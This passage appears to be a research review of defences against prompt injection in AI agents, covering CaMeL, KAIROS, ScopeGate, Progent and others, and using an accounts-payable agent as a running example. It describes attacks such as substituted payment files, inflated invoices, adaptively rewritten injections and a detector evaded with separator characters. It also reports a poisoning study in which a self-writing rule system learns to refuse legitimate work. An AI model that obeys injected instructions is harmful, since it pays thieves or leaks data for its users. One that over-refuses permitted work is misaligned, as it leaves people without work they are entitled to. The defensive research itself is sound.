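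Across all three models, the attacker succeeded in two of RANDORI's 1,296 attacked runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it specifies, and the attacker replaces the file with a malicious payment request. The planner had endorsed the file's contents, as the task required. Without endorsement, the labels block both the attack and the genuine task.

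Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers encountered the same payment case and placed it outside their threat model. CaMeL failed to stop one other attack, which the benchmark counted as successful merely because the agent quoted a hotel review. FIDES and a fourth system, TACIT, each had a failure for the same reason. Garby and colleagues conclude that four independent systems have reached the limit of what information-flow control can do.

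The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four systems were tested on the same benchmark and one of the two shared cases is a scoring error in that benchmark. The argument from the payment case doesn't depend on the agreement, however. When a user wants the agent to do what a document asks, a malicious document and an honest one have the same label, so they can be told apart only by judging their content.

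### Authority for each part of an action

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, accepts that limit openly and tries to make endorsements as narrow as possible. A check that asks whether a whole call is trusted has to accept or refuse everything in it. Santos-Grueiro requires separate authority for three parts:

- each field that selects or directs the action, such as the recipient;
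- the exact effect of any content that the receiving system will interpret, such as a command or a change to a program;
- the act of making this call now, including any repeat of it.

Untrusted text can supply a value only through a typed release, which endorses one checked value for one field. For example, a coding agent may read an error log that names a broken file. A release can allow that filename into the field that specifies which file to edit, but the log cannot also mark the edit as approved or trigger a second one. Just before execution, ordinary software confirms that all three kinds of authority refer to the same action.

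The third requirement would stop the accounts agent from paying the duplicate invoice. The firm could issue one permission to pay for each order, and the software would use it up with the first payment. A typed release for the amount would confirm that the figure is a sum below $2,000, but it would also accept $1,900 unless someone had programmed the software to compare the amount with the order.

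Santos-Grueiro ran the system on 400 coding episodes and saw no unauthorised field, effect or call get through. The agent completed its task safely in 231 of them, so the zero count includes many episodes in which it did not finish the work.

The system is explicitly not designed to ensure that the agent makes good decisions. Santos-Grueiro notes that a repair to a program can be wrong even when every field has proper authority. Text that the agent merely copies may also mislead a person who reads it later. The inflated invoice and the slanted report fall under these two exclusions.

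### Who assigns the labels

All these systems depend on someone assigning the first labels correctly, and Narisetty and colleagues think designers have specified this step too loosely. Most designs trust whatever the user types, so a clerk who pastes a supplier's email into a request gives the email the manager's authority. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it, whereas a fail-safe default would treat it as untrusted.

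Checking a plan before it runs can catch some mistakes in what the planner does with labelled data. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each CaMeL program into a diagram of its possible steps and use a standard verification tool to search for a path that breaks a rule. For instance, the firm could require any plan that makes a payment to compare the invoice with an order first. If the tool finds a path that skips the comparison, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. The method treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

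A simpler option is to label whole tools instead of individual values. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a prototype called SAMOS that sits between an agent and its tools, so the agent needs no changes. A developer marks each tool as reading or writing confidential or public data. Once the agent has read something public, SAMOS blocks it from opening confidential data in the same session. This stopped a known attack in which a message on a public software project led an agent to publish details from the owner's private projects.

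The rule is too coarse for the accounts agent. If the firm marked supplier emails as public and the ledger as confidential, opening one email would lock the agent out of the ledger. SAMOS also protects only secrets, so it would do nothing about a wrong amount.

### From research to products

The code for CaMeL and FIDES is public, and Foerster and colleagues built their computer-use agents on both. There are also signs of commercial use. Narisetty and colleagues' remark about forgotten labels implies that FIDES is used outside the laboratory. The software vendor Archestra's page on the two-model pattern suggests that its product for securing agents uses the pattern, though the page is not evidence of how well the product works.

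Kolluri and colleagues report that the best-known agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot, instead ask a person to confirm consequential actions by default. Copilot's chat assistant in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but requests the user's approval for others. With this approach, developers don't have to label data or write policies, but the user has to judge each action, often without knowing which text led the agent to propose it.

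## The case for judging doubtful actions one at a time

An honest supplier's email and a dishonest one carry the same label, so some researchers conclude that a model or a person has to read the request and judge whether carrying it out would serve the user. They want developers to train models that are harder to deceive, and they want a second model or a person to approve or reject each doubtful action before it takes effect.

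One objection is that the judge also reads the attacker's text and could be compromised by it. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to verify, and nobody can verify a language model. Narisetty and colleagues think the field has already learned that "the gate must not be a model". Defenders of judgement reply that ordinary software can be the gate, controlling every way out, deciding the clear cases and passing only the rest to the judge.

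### How KAIROS holds an action back

KAIROS, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues built, works this way. In their example, a developer asks an agent to set up a software project, and the agent follows an attacker's guide. One step is to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone records a change to the project. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so a monitor that can only allow or refuse the step risks blocking a harmless hook or allowing a malicious one.

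KAIROS can also defer the decision by writing the hook to a copy of the project that only the agent sees, while the agent carries on. When the agent records a change, the hook runs and tries to send the developer's private key to an outside address. The policy blocks that request. The judge now has evidence of what the hook does and discards it, so the hook never reaches the real project.

The agent runs inside a small virtual machine and can reach the outside only through a shared folder, the network and the user's terminal. Software on the host computer intercepts this traffic, so the same checks apply whether it comes from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. The checks add about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to a network request.

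The three guarantees of confinement, under which nothing takes effect outside until the monitor releases it, rest on three assumptions:

- the monitored channels are the only ways out;
- the company that runs the agent's model doesn't collude with the attacker, because KAIROS logs traffic to the model but doesn't block it;
- the host computer and the monitor work correctly.

Hempel and colleagues exclude escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels of the kind Lampson described, and attacks that only stop the agent from working.

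For each effect, the policy applies three rules in order.

1. If the operator has written a rule against the effect, refuse it.
2. If every value that steers the effect comes from a trusted source, and its destination may receive the data it carries, release it. The steering values include the recipient, the network address and the command to run.
3. Otherwise, defer it to the judge.

Whether and how an action can be deferred depends on its effect. A file change goes into the agent's private copy. A request that changes something elsewhere, such as a payment, waits at the boundary while the agent continues with a placeholder reply. A request for information can't wait, because the agent needs the answer, so the judge decides on it immediately.

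If the accounts agent asked to pay a doubtful invoice, it would receive a placeholder and could do other work while the payment was held. But the prototype can hold only one group of effects at a time, so a second doubtful payment would force the judge to decide on the first. If the judge refused the first payment, the monitor would have to tell the agent, because the agent's context would still contain the placeholder.

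The judge can be a person, another program or a language model. In the tests it was usually GPT-4.1, without tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the deferred effects and a record of what led to them, with untrusted text marked as data. It also receives the source of each value, for example that an amount came from a file and not from the user's message. Hempel and colleagues avoid the bare label "untrusted" because a language model tends to treat it as a verdict.

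### What judgement adds

Hempel and colleagues compared KAIROS with other defences on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
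| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| KAIROS, refusing everything doubtful | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for judging doubtful actions one at a time. When every doubtful action was refused instead, the agent completed only half as many ordinary tasks and was not measurably safer. KAIROS's small lead over the undefended agent means little, because each configuration ran only once.

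These attacks hardly tested the judge, though. About as many succeeded when KAIROS refused everything doubtful, so that the judge could not have let them through. Most of the attacks that defeated the full system therefore probably used effects that the policy itself released. Hempel and colleagues attribute the security to the policy and the recovery of lost work to the judge. Without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects, and the judge released all but one of the rest. Under attack, the judge refused more than half of the effects it reviewed.

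KAIROS also uses far fewer tokens than CaMeL. It used 17.7% more than an unprotected agent when there was no attack and 33.6% more under attack, while CaMeL uses nearly three times as many as an unprotected agent.

Hempel and colleagues rank the defences by "net resilient performance", which multiplies the share of tasks completed when there is no attack by the share of attacks that fail. KAIROS scores 82.8, Progent 69.2, CaMeL 37.9 and no defence 43.8. The two shares are more useful separately than as a product, which ranks CaMeL below no defence. A firm whose agent pays invoices would hardly agree with that ranking, because a fraudulent payment usually costs more than a task left for a clerk.

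KAIROS can also handle open-ended tasks, where the agent has to discover what to do as it goes. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, it reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. The agent completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks with KAIROS and 53.3% without it. Under attack, KAIROS lowered task completion from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on an effect the monitor was holding. Tasks that had to continue past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that had to continue past two or more kept 62%.

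All these benchmarks simulate their tools in software, so Hempel and colleagues connected KAIROS to them through an adapter that passed it tool calls by name. In real use, the monitor would receive only file operations and network requests, and the judge would have to infer what they meant. None of the benchmarks included an attack made up of individually legitimate steps, the kind of attack for which judging the whole record should help most.

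### How an attacker can deceive the judge

A stronger test used AutoDojo, an extension of AgentDojo in which a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against KAIROS and 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues regard 8.8% as a lower bound, because the attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. An attacker who knew the judge and could see its inputs would probably do better.

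The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to do what a document asks. The judge mistook the document's instructions for the user's own. CaMeL and RANDORI also failed on this kind of task, and it is where a judge is most needed. The results show that a judge recovers a great deal of ordinary work, but they are much weaker evidence that it can tell malicious documents from legitimate ones.

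The judge can't avoid the attacker's text, because that text is the evidence. Hempel and colleagues suggest passing it on only in restricted forms, such as a number or a date, which would give an attacker less room to argue. The judge would also have less evidence. If it saw only "$1,900", it could not assess the supplier's reason for the increase.

The judge's narrow authority limits the damage. It can release only effects that the policy deferred and can never override a refusal. If its answer is unreadable or the call to it fails, KAIROS treats the result as a refusal. Hempel and colleagues left refusing rules out of the test policies because they did not want to block the known attacks by design, but a real operator would write some. If the firm's payment software also enforces the approved list and the $2,000 limit, an attacker who completely controls the judge still can't exceed $20,000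 a day.

Some bad payments would never reach the judge. KAIROS decides whether a value is trusted by looking for the same value in material from trusted sources, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Suppose the firm trusts its ledger and the agent has already read an entry for $1,900 from last March. The amount on an inflated invoice for $1,900 would then count as trusted, and the policy would release the payment. The matching also fails if the agent rewrites a value, such as by spelling out a figure in words. Against an agent that does this deliberately, only the guarantees of confinement hold.

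A larger judge is not always better. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, the two larger judges performed about equally. Replacing the mid-sized judge with the smallest lowered the combined score by more than ten points for two of the three agents but raised it for the third. Using the same model as agent and judge did not consistently lower the score, but each combination was tested only once, against fixed attacks. An attacker who optimises a message against that model might well deceive both the agent and the judge.

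### Training models to resist

A language model is useful as a judge only to the extent that it resists deception, so progress in training matters for the judge as well as the agent. Defences against such deception had a poor record up to 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences. According to Narisetty and colleagues, attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two prompting methods, one that marks outside text as data and one that repeats the user's task after it. They succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and more than 90% of the time against two commercial detectors. Human attackers eventually defeated every defence.

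Detectors are a simple kind of judge, and their good test results can mislead. One detector, Attention Tracker, separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another set. An attacker got every attack past it by adding a few separator characters.

Persistence also helps an attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and a hundred attempts 63%. Narisetty and colleagues give the same figures but attribute them to a separate Gray Swan test of coding agents. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

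1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives similar figures for newer models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares both sets of results with the formula.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
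| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If 63% of situations were vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the rest were immune, the average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, about 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly the results for Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts would then almost always succeed against some firms and never against others, and a firm couldn't tell from the average which group it was in. An attacker who learns from each failure could also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

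The older and newer benchmarks aren't directly comparable, so the table doesn't show how much Claude improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Anthropic retired the older one because its models had come close to the best possible score. The newer one has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks were chosen because they worked against several models, and they don't adapt to the model being tested.

Anthropic therefore also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refine their attacks. With extended thinking switched on, the results were as follows.

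| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success after added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 4.8 had let through 7.03% of attempts in the coding tests, so the improvement over a few months was large. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the target's set-up or get 200 unnoticed attempts. The coding test was easier to pass in one respect, because the attacking system had practised on earlier models rather than on Opus 5.

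The safeguards in the last column include a form of judging by a second system. Probes inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. For browsing, Anthropic tested "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both separately. This is a good reason to combine them, unless text that gets past the probes also makes the resulting action look harmless to the classifier. Although no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, by a standard statistical rule the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 3/129, or about 2%.

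More capable models aren't necessarily harder to deceive. Without safeguards, attacks on web browsing succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. A model's resistance can also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

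Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, which makes Luna slightly more resistant. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Luna succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, more than twice as often as attacks on Sol. A firm choosing a judge can't safely rely on one published rate and would do better to test candidates on its own kind of work.

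Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on a small technology site, says the weakness is in how the model handles text that users paste in themselves. If that is right, a clerk who pastes in a supplier's email gives it the wrong label and also makes the model easier to deceive.

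Cheaper models are improving too, which matters if a firm wants a judge to read hundreds of requests a day. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work.

Narisetty and colleagues note that OpenAI nevertheless considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic's tests also use only malicious instructions, so a model could pass them all and still believe a covering note that gives a false reason for a higher price.

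### Asking a person

A human reviewer can call a buyer, remember a dispute from last year and take responsibility for the decision. But NVIDIA, AWS and Haugland have warned that a person who approves many requests in a row may stop reading them. Their warnings give no figure for how often a tired reviewer approves something harmful.

The results for KAIROS suggest why the habit is hard to avoid. In the runs without an attack, the right answer to a deferred request was almost always yes. Suppose a clerk reviews ten payments a day and one in 500 is fraudulent. Over 260 working days, the clerk will see 2,600 payments and about five frauds. Approving everything will be correct 99.8% of the time and will feel like good judgement. Sending the clerk only the doubtful payments helps, because there are fewer to review and a larger share of them should be refused.

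Even an attentive reviewer may not know what a request will do. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines approvals that name a command correctly but leave out some of its effects. In one case, an agent working on Vite, a widely used web-development project, asked to install the project's software packages, and the user approved that one command. The installation then ran another script, as the project's settings required, and changed files in the workspace. The approval record didn't include the file changes. An attacker who can edit a project's settings can attach a harmful script to a harmless command in the same way.

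Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule based on the record alone can always separate harmless requests from harmful ones. Suppose two installations produce identical records, but one is harmless and the other runs an attacker's script. The rule must approve both with the same probability. To be right every time, it would have to approve the harmless one with probability 1 and the harmful one with probability 0, so it must be wrong at least some of the time. The same argument applies to a person who sees only the command.

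The remedy is to show reviewers more before they decide. Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approvals with what happened afterwards, using six broad types of effect, such as changing files or using the network.

| Information about the request | Approvals that missed at least one effect |
|---|---|
| The approval record alone | 40 of 111 |
| Also what such commands normally do | 17 of 111 |
| Also the project's settings | 13 of 111 |

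They then built a tool that predicts a command's effects from these sources and adds them to the request. On 17 further workflows, the number of effects missing from the records fell from 10 to 3. This gives the reviewer more information but can lead to extra requests for approval, which makes inattention more likely. The types of effect are also very broad, so a prediction that an installation will use the network doesn't show whether it will download a package or send out a password.

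Accounting software can create the same gap. A clerk might approve the agent's request to mark an invoice as checked without knowing that the software automatically pays every checked invoice that night. KAIROS avoids much of this problem because it holds the effects, whatever command caused them. Here, though, it would also have to guard the payment software, because on the agent's machine it could detect the change to the invoice but not the payment that followed.

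### What a judge would need to know

Fixed rules can stop an agent from deleting files, disclosing the ledger by email or paying a substituted account, so for these attacks a judge is useful only as a second chance to catch a mistake in the rules. The inflated invoice also needs no judge if the buyer's order states the price. A judge becomes useful when the firm could not have agreed a price in advance.

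Suppose a plumber on the approved list repairs a leak and bills $1,900 for 19 hours' work, when the job took 11. No order states the right figure. A judge might notice that the building's visitor log shows the plumber on site for 11 hours, or that a similar repair last year took ten. Ordinary software can check the visitor log too, once someone has thought of it, but a judge can use evidence nobody thought of when the firm wrote its rules.

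To do this, it needs access to that evidence. The judge in KAIROS has no tools and sees only the record of the agent's work. If the deceived agent never opened the visitor log, the judge doesn't see it either, and its main evidence is the plumber's own invoice. The firm could let the judge search the firm's records, or instruct it to refuse any unusual charge that no employee has confirmed. Searching would expose the judge to more text that outsiders can influence, and requiring confirmation would give part of the work back to the buyer.

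The slanted report is harder to get to a judge. If the agent gives the report to the manager as its final answer, KAIROS doesn't hold it. If the agent emails it, the policy releases it because the recipient is trusted and may read everything in it. To have the report judged, the firm would have to add a rule that defers every report.

The judge would then need delivery records, prices and complaints for all the suppliers, including those that send no flattering emails. It should probably not receive the suppliers' emails, because empty praise might sway it, as it swayed one of the models in Baxi and colleagues' résumé test. With the draft report and the firm's own records, it could still detect that the report leaves out three late deliveries. Whether those deliveries should outweigh a lower price depends on what the manager values, which the manager would have to tell the judge.

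## Can a written policy tell a wrong action from a right one?

The four views differ first on how much of a user's intention a firm can write down before the agent reads anything hostile. If the firm can write down nearly all of it, ordinary software can check each action against the policy without a model or person having to judge. But when much of the intention depends on what the agent will find in its email, any policy must either permit some wrong actions or refuse some right ones.

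Software can check a tool call in three increasing grades of detail:

- a tool check establishes whether the agent may use this tool at all;
- a value check establishes whether the tool's arguments may take these values, such as this supplier and this amount;
- a task check establishes whether the call serves the task that the user set.

The accounts agent's approved list and $2,000 limit are value checks. Researchers mostly argue about the task check, but common software for building agents provides much more limited checks.

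### What the common frameworks check

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, two general frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit examined whether the software compares the values in a tool call with a policy before running it, and refuses the call if the comparison fails. All three had a tool check by default, but none had a value check.

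LangChain looks up the tool that the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. An attacker's account number would pass that check because it has the same form as a legitimate one. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer choose which actions to offer and restrict the key that the agent uses, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

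Developers can add a value check, and Mellafe Zuvic does not present the gap as a formal vulnerability. The audit covered only public code at fixed versions, so Stripe's servers may check more. Still, a firm that built its accounts agent on these defaults would start without an approved list.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program between the model and its tools. It handles each call in five steps.

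1. Scope: refuse the call if the policy does not list the tool.
2. Authorisation: refuse it if a restricted argument, such as an account number, has a value that is not on the list for that argument.
3. Money ceiling: refuse it unless the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, refuse a call that comes without a trusted key. Such a key identifies one intended action, so a payment service can recognise a repeat.
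5. Default: allow only a call that has passed every step, and treat any error as a refusal.

The third step is worded oddly because an earlier version, which refused any amount greater than the ceiling, failed. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for which every such comparison is false, so a payment with that value as its amount went through. The corrected version allows a payment only if the check confirms that its amount is within the range.

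The main demonstration used a fixed tool call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried out the call, but ScopeGate refused it. ScopeGate also refused all 48 scripted attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal. In all ten trials with Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the deceived model attempted the forbidden payout and ScopeGate blocked it.

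One person designed ScopeGate, wrote the tests and ran them on simulated payments. The evidence is weakest for ordinary work, because the tests included only ten harmless calls. ScopeGate allowed all ten, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

The steps show exactly where a value check stops helping the accounts agent.

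| Step | Substituted account | Inflated invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Passes, because the agent may use the payment tool | Passes |
| Authorisation | Refused, because the account number is not on the list | Passes, because the account belongs to an approved supplier |
| Money ceiling | Not reached | Passes, because $1,900 is below $2,000 |
| Idempotency | Not reached | Passes, because the firm's software supplied a key |
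| Outcome | Stopped | Paid |

A ceiling of $1,100 would stop the inflated invoice, but ScopeGate sets one ceiling per tool for the whole conversation, so it would also block every larger bill. The firm would need a separate ceiling for each purchase, taken from the buyer's order.

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because the email that corrupts a call could then corrupt the policy too. The firm can accept this restriction because its agent does one job. A general assistant gets a new job with every request, and nobody will write a policy for each.

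### Policies that a model writes for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system from Google that has a language model write the policy instead. The model reads the user's request and any context that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names, and writes rules for that one request, with a reason for each that people can audit. Ordinary software enforces the rules. The model that writes them never sees the contents of an email, so a hostile email cannot change them.

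Suppose Alice asks her agent to answer urgent emails from work. Conseca's policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids the agent from deleting anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed about as many, 12.2, under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes.

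The evaluation also included a planted email that told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to another employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is a task check, because the same action passes or fails depending on what the user asked for. But the test was very small, with invented tasks and a single planted email.

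A deceived agent could exploit gaps in Alice's policy. The policy would let it send the firm's ledger to any colleague, provided the subject line contained "urgent". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the general weakness of Conseca that a compromised planner can look for harmful actions the policy allows. An attacker might also exploit the trusted context, because Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype trusts file names, and a supplier chooses the name of the file it attaches.

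A more basic limit, which Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge, is that a model that sees only trusted text cannot predict which actions a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email" will need. Likewise, if the manager asks the accounts agent to pay today's invoices, the policy writer has not seen them, so the best it can do is repeat the firm's existing rule, which allows payments to approved suppliers up to $2,000.

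### Policies that change as the agent works

A policy could become more exact once the agent has read the invoices, but by then its context may contain an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that clearing the context and starting again with a new policy is safe but discards the agent's work. They suggest writing policies in a language precise enough for software to determine how each change affects the agent's privileges.

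Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Progent*. In their example, a user tells an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week".

1. A model reads the request and writes a first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes to add the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.
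3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the policy so that the agent can post only to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this deceives the model, it proposes to add the tool for sending email.

Progent applies the third change automatically but needs approval for the second and fourth. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

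A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks this by searching for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If it finds one, the change takes effect only with approval. An operator can have a person decide, or set the system to refuse or accept all such changes. Unless the operator chooses to accept them all, a hostile email cannot enlarge the agent's permissions unnoticed, even if it completely controls the model that writes the policy.

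In Shi and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval. But the solver checks only whether a change would expand permissions. In the example, the legitimate request to post on Slack and the malicious request to forward the inbox both arrive by email and expand the policy, so the approver has to decide which one fits the task.

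The inflated invoice might never reach the approver. Suppose the policy allows payments to Harbour Paper of up to $2,000. The agent opens the invoice for $1,900, and the model changes the rule to allow only a payment of exactly $1,900, to make it more precise. Progent accepts the change automatically because it narrows the policy. The firm can now pay the inflated amount without approval, but would need approval to pay the correct $1,100.

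### An independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues reran Progent on part of AgentDojo, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used eight tasks from each of three groups and repeated the test three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step the user had already approved, hoping the policy writer would allow it.

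| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The averages include the office tasks, on which no attack worked even without a defence. Progent halved the useful work on those tasks. On the banking tasks, it cut successful attacks by nine-tenths without reducing the number of tasks completed, although the small model failed about two-thirds of the tasks with or without it. Progent also needed roughly 15 times as many model calls per task.

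The adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one because its gentler wording was less likely to persuade the agent. Narisetty and colleagues therefore do not take the 2.6% as proof that Progent resists a determined attacker. Hempel and colleagues used a stronger agent and saw more attacks get past Progent.

Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack designed to use only actions the policy already allowed. They say such an attack might succeed and plan to study it next. Their results therefore support value checks against attacks like the substituted account, but they did not test a case like the inflated invoice.

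### Rules learned from past attacks

A policy could also improve with experience. In Self-Evolving Defense (SED), one model judges whether an agent's finished work did harm, and another writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Later tasks run under the stored rules.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found that one successful attack could make a system that writes its own security rules refuse legitimate work. They hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private Slack channel in content that an agent would read, and the agent obeyed. The system, SED, correctly classified this as harmful but wrote a rule against adding people to channels, although the agent's mistake was following an instruction from an untrusted source.

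Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people (five tasks, each repeated ten times). Afterwards it completed 18. In a second batch it completed 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but at least one task failed in each of the ten repetitions of the main test. Performance on unrelated tasks did not drop. The original attack failed in all 60 further attempts, so a security test that counted only successful attacks would have given SED a perfect score.

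The same could happen to the accounts agent. After paying a thief once, it might learn to refuse any payment requested by email, which is how nearly all of its payments start.

The poisoning works only on an agent that obeys the first injection, and three of the five models that Noor and Jiang screened did not obey it. The poisoning can also happen without an attacker, because SED's judge sometimes misclassified legitimate work, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as an attack.

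Noor and Jiang tried two repairs. The first showed the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate request, and raised completion from 52% to 82%. The second tested each new rule on invented legitimate requests, rewrote it if it blocked them, and raised completion from 52% to 88%. On a second model, the first repair raised completion from 44% to 72% and the second raised it to 60%. The agent still refused some legitimate requests when the rule was correct, because it applied the rule too cautiously to any request that resembled the attack.

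### How much the user leaves open

In all these systems, the policy can be no more exact than the request it is based on. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into three kinds by how much the user leaves for outside content to determine. The accounts agent could receive any of them.

| Kind of task | What the user states | Example for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | The action and all its details | "Pay Harbour Paper $1,100 for order 2207." |
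| Open in its parameters | The action, but not all its details | "Pay Harbour Paper's latest invoice." |
| Open in its actions | Neither | "Do whatever today's supplier emails ask." |

A policy for the first request can name the exact payment, so it blocks the inflated invoice. In the second request, the amount comes from the invoice, and in the third, the suppliers determine almost everything.

Ma and colleagues measured attack success by task type on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Their attacking model rewrote its injections after each round. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

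| Defence | Open in actions | Open in parameters | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| ProtectAI | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| ROPE | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |

DataFilter, PIGuard and ProtectAI try to remove injected instructions from what the agent reads. They did worst where the user's request was most open-ended, because the attacker did not need to write anything that looked like an instruction. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker added an "account verification fee" of 0.01 and a notice that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard found nothing to remove, and the agent paid the attacker.

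A list of approved accounts would have stopped that payment, but not the same bill with the right account and a false amount.

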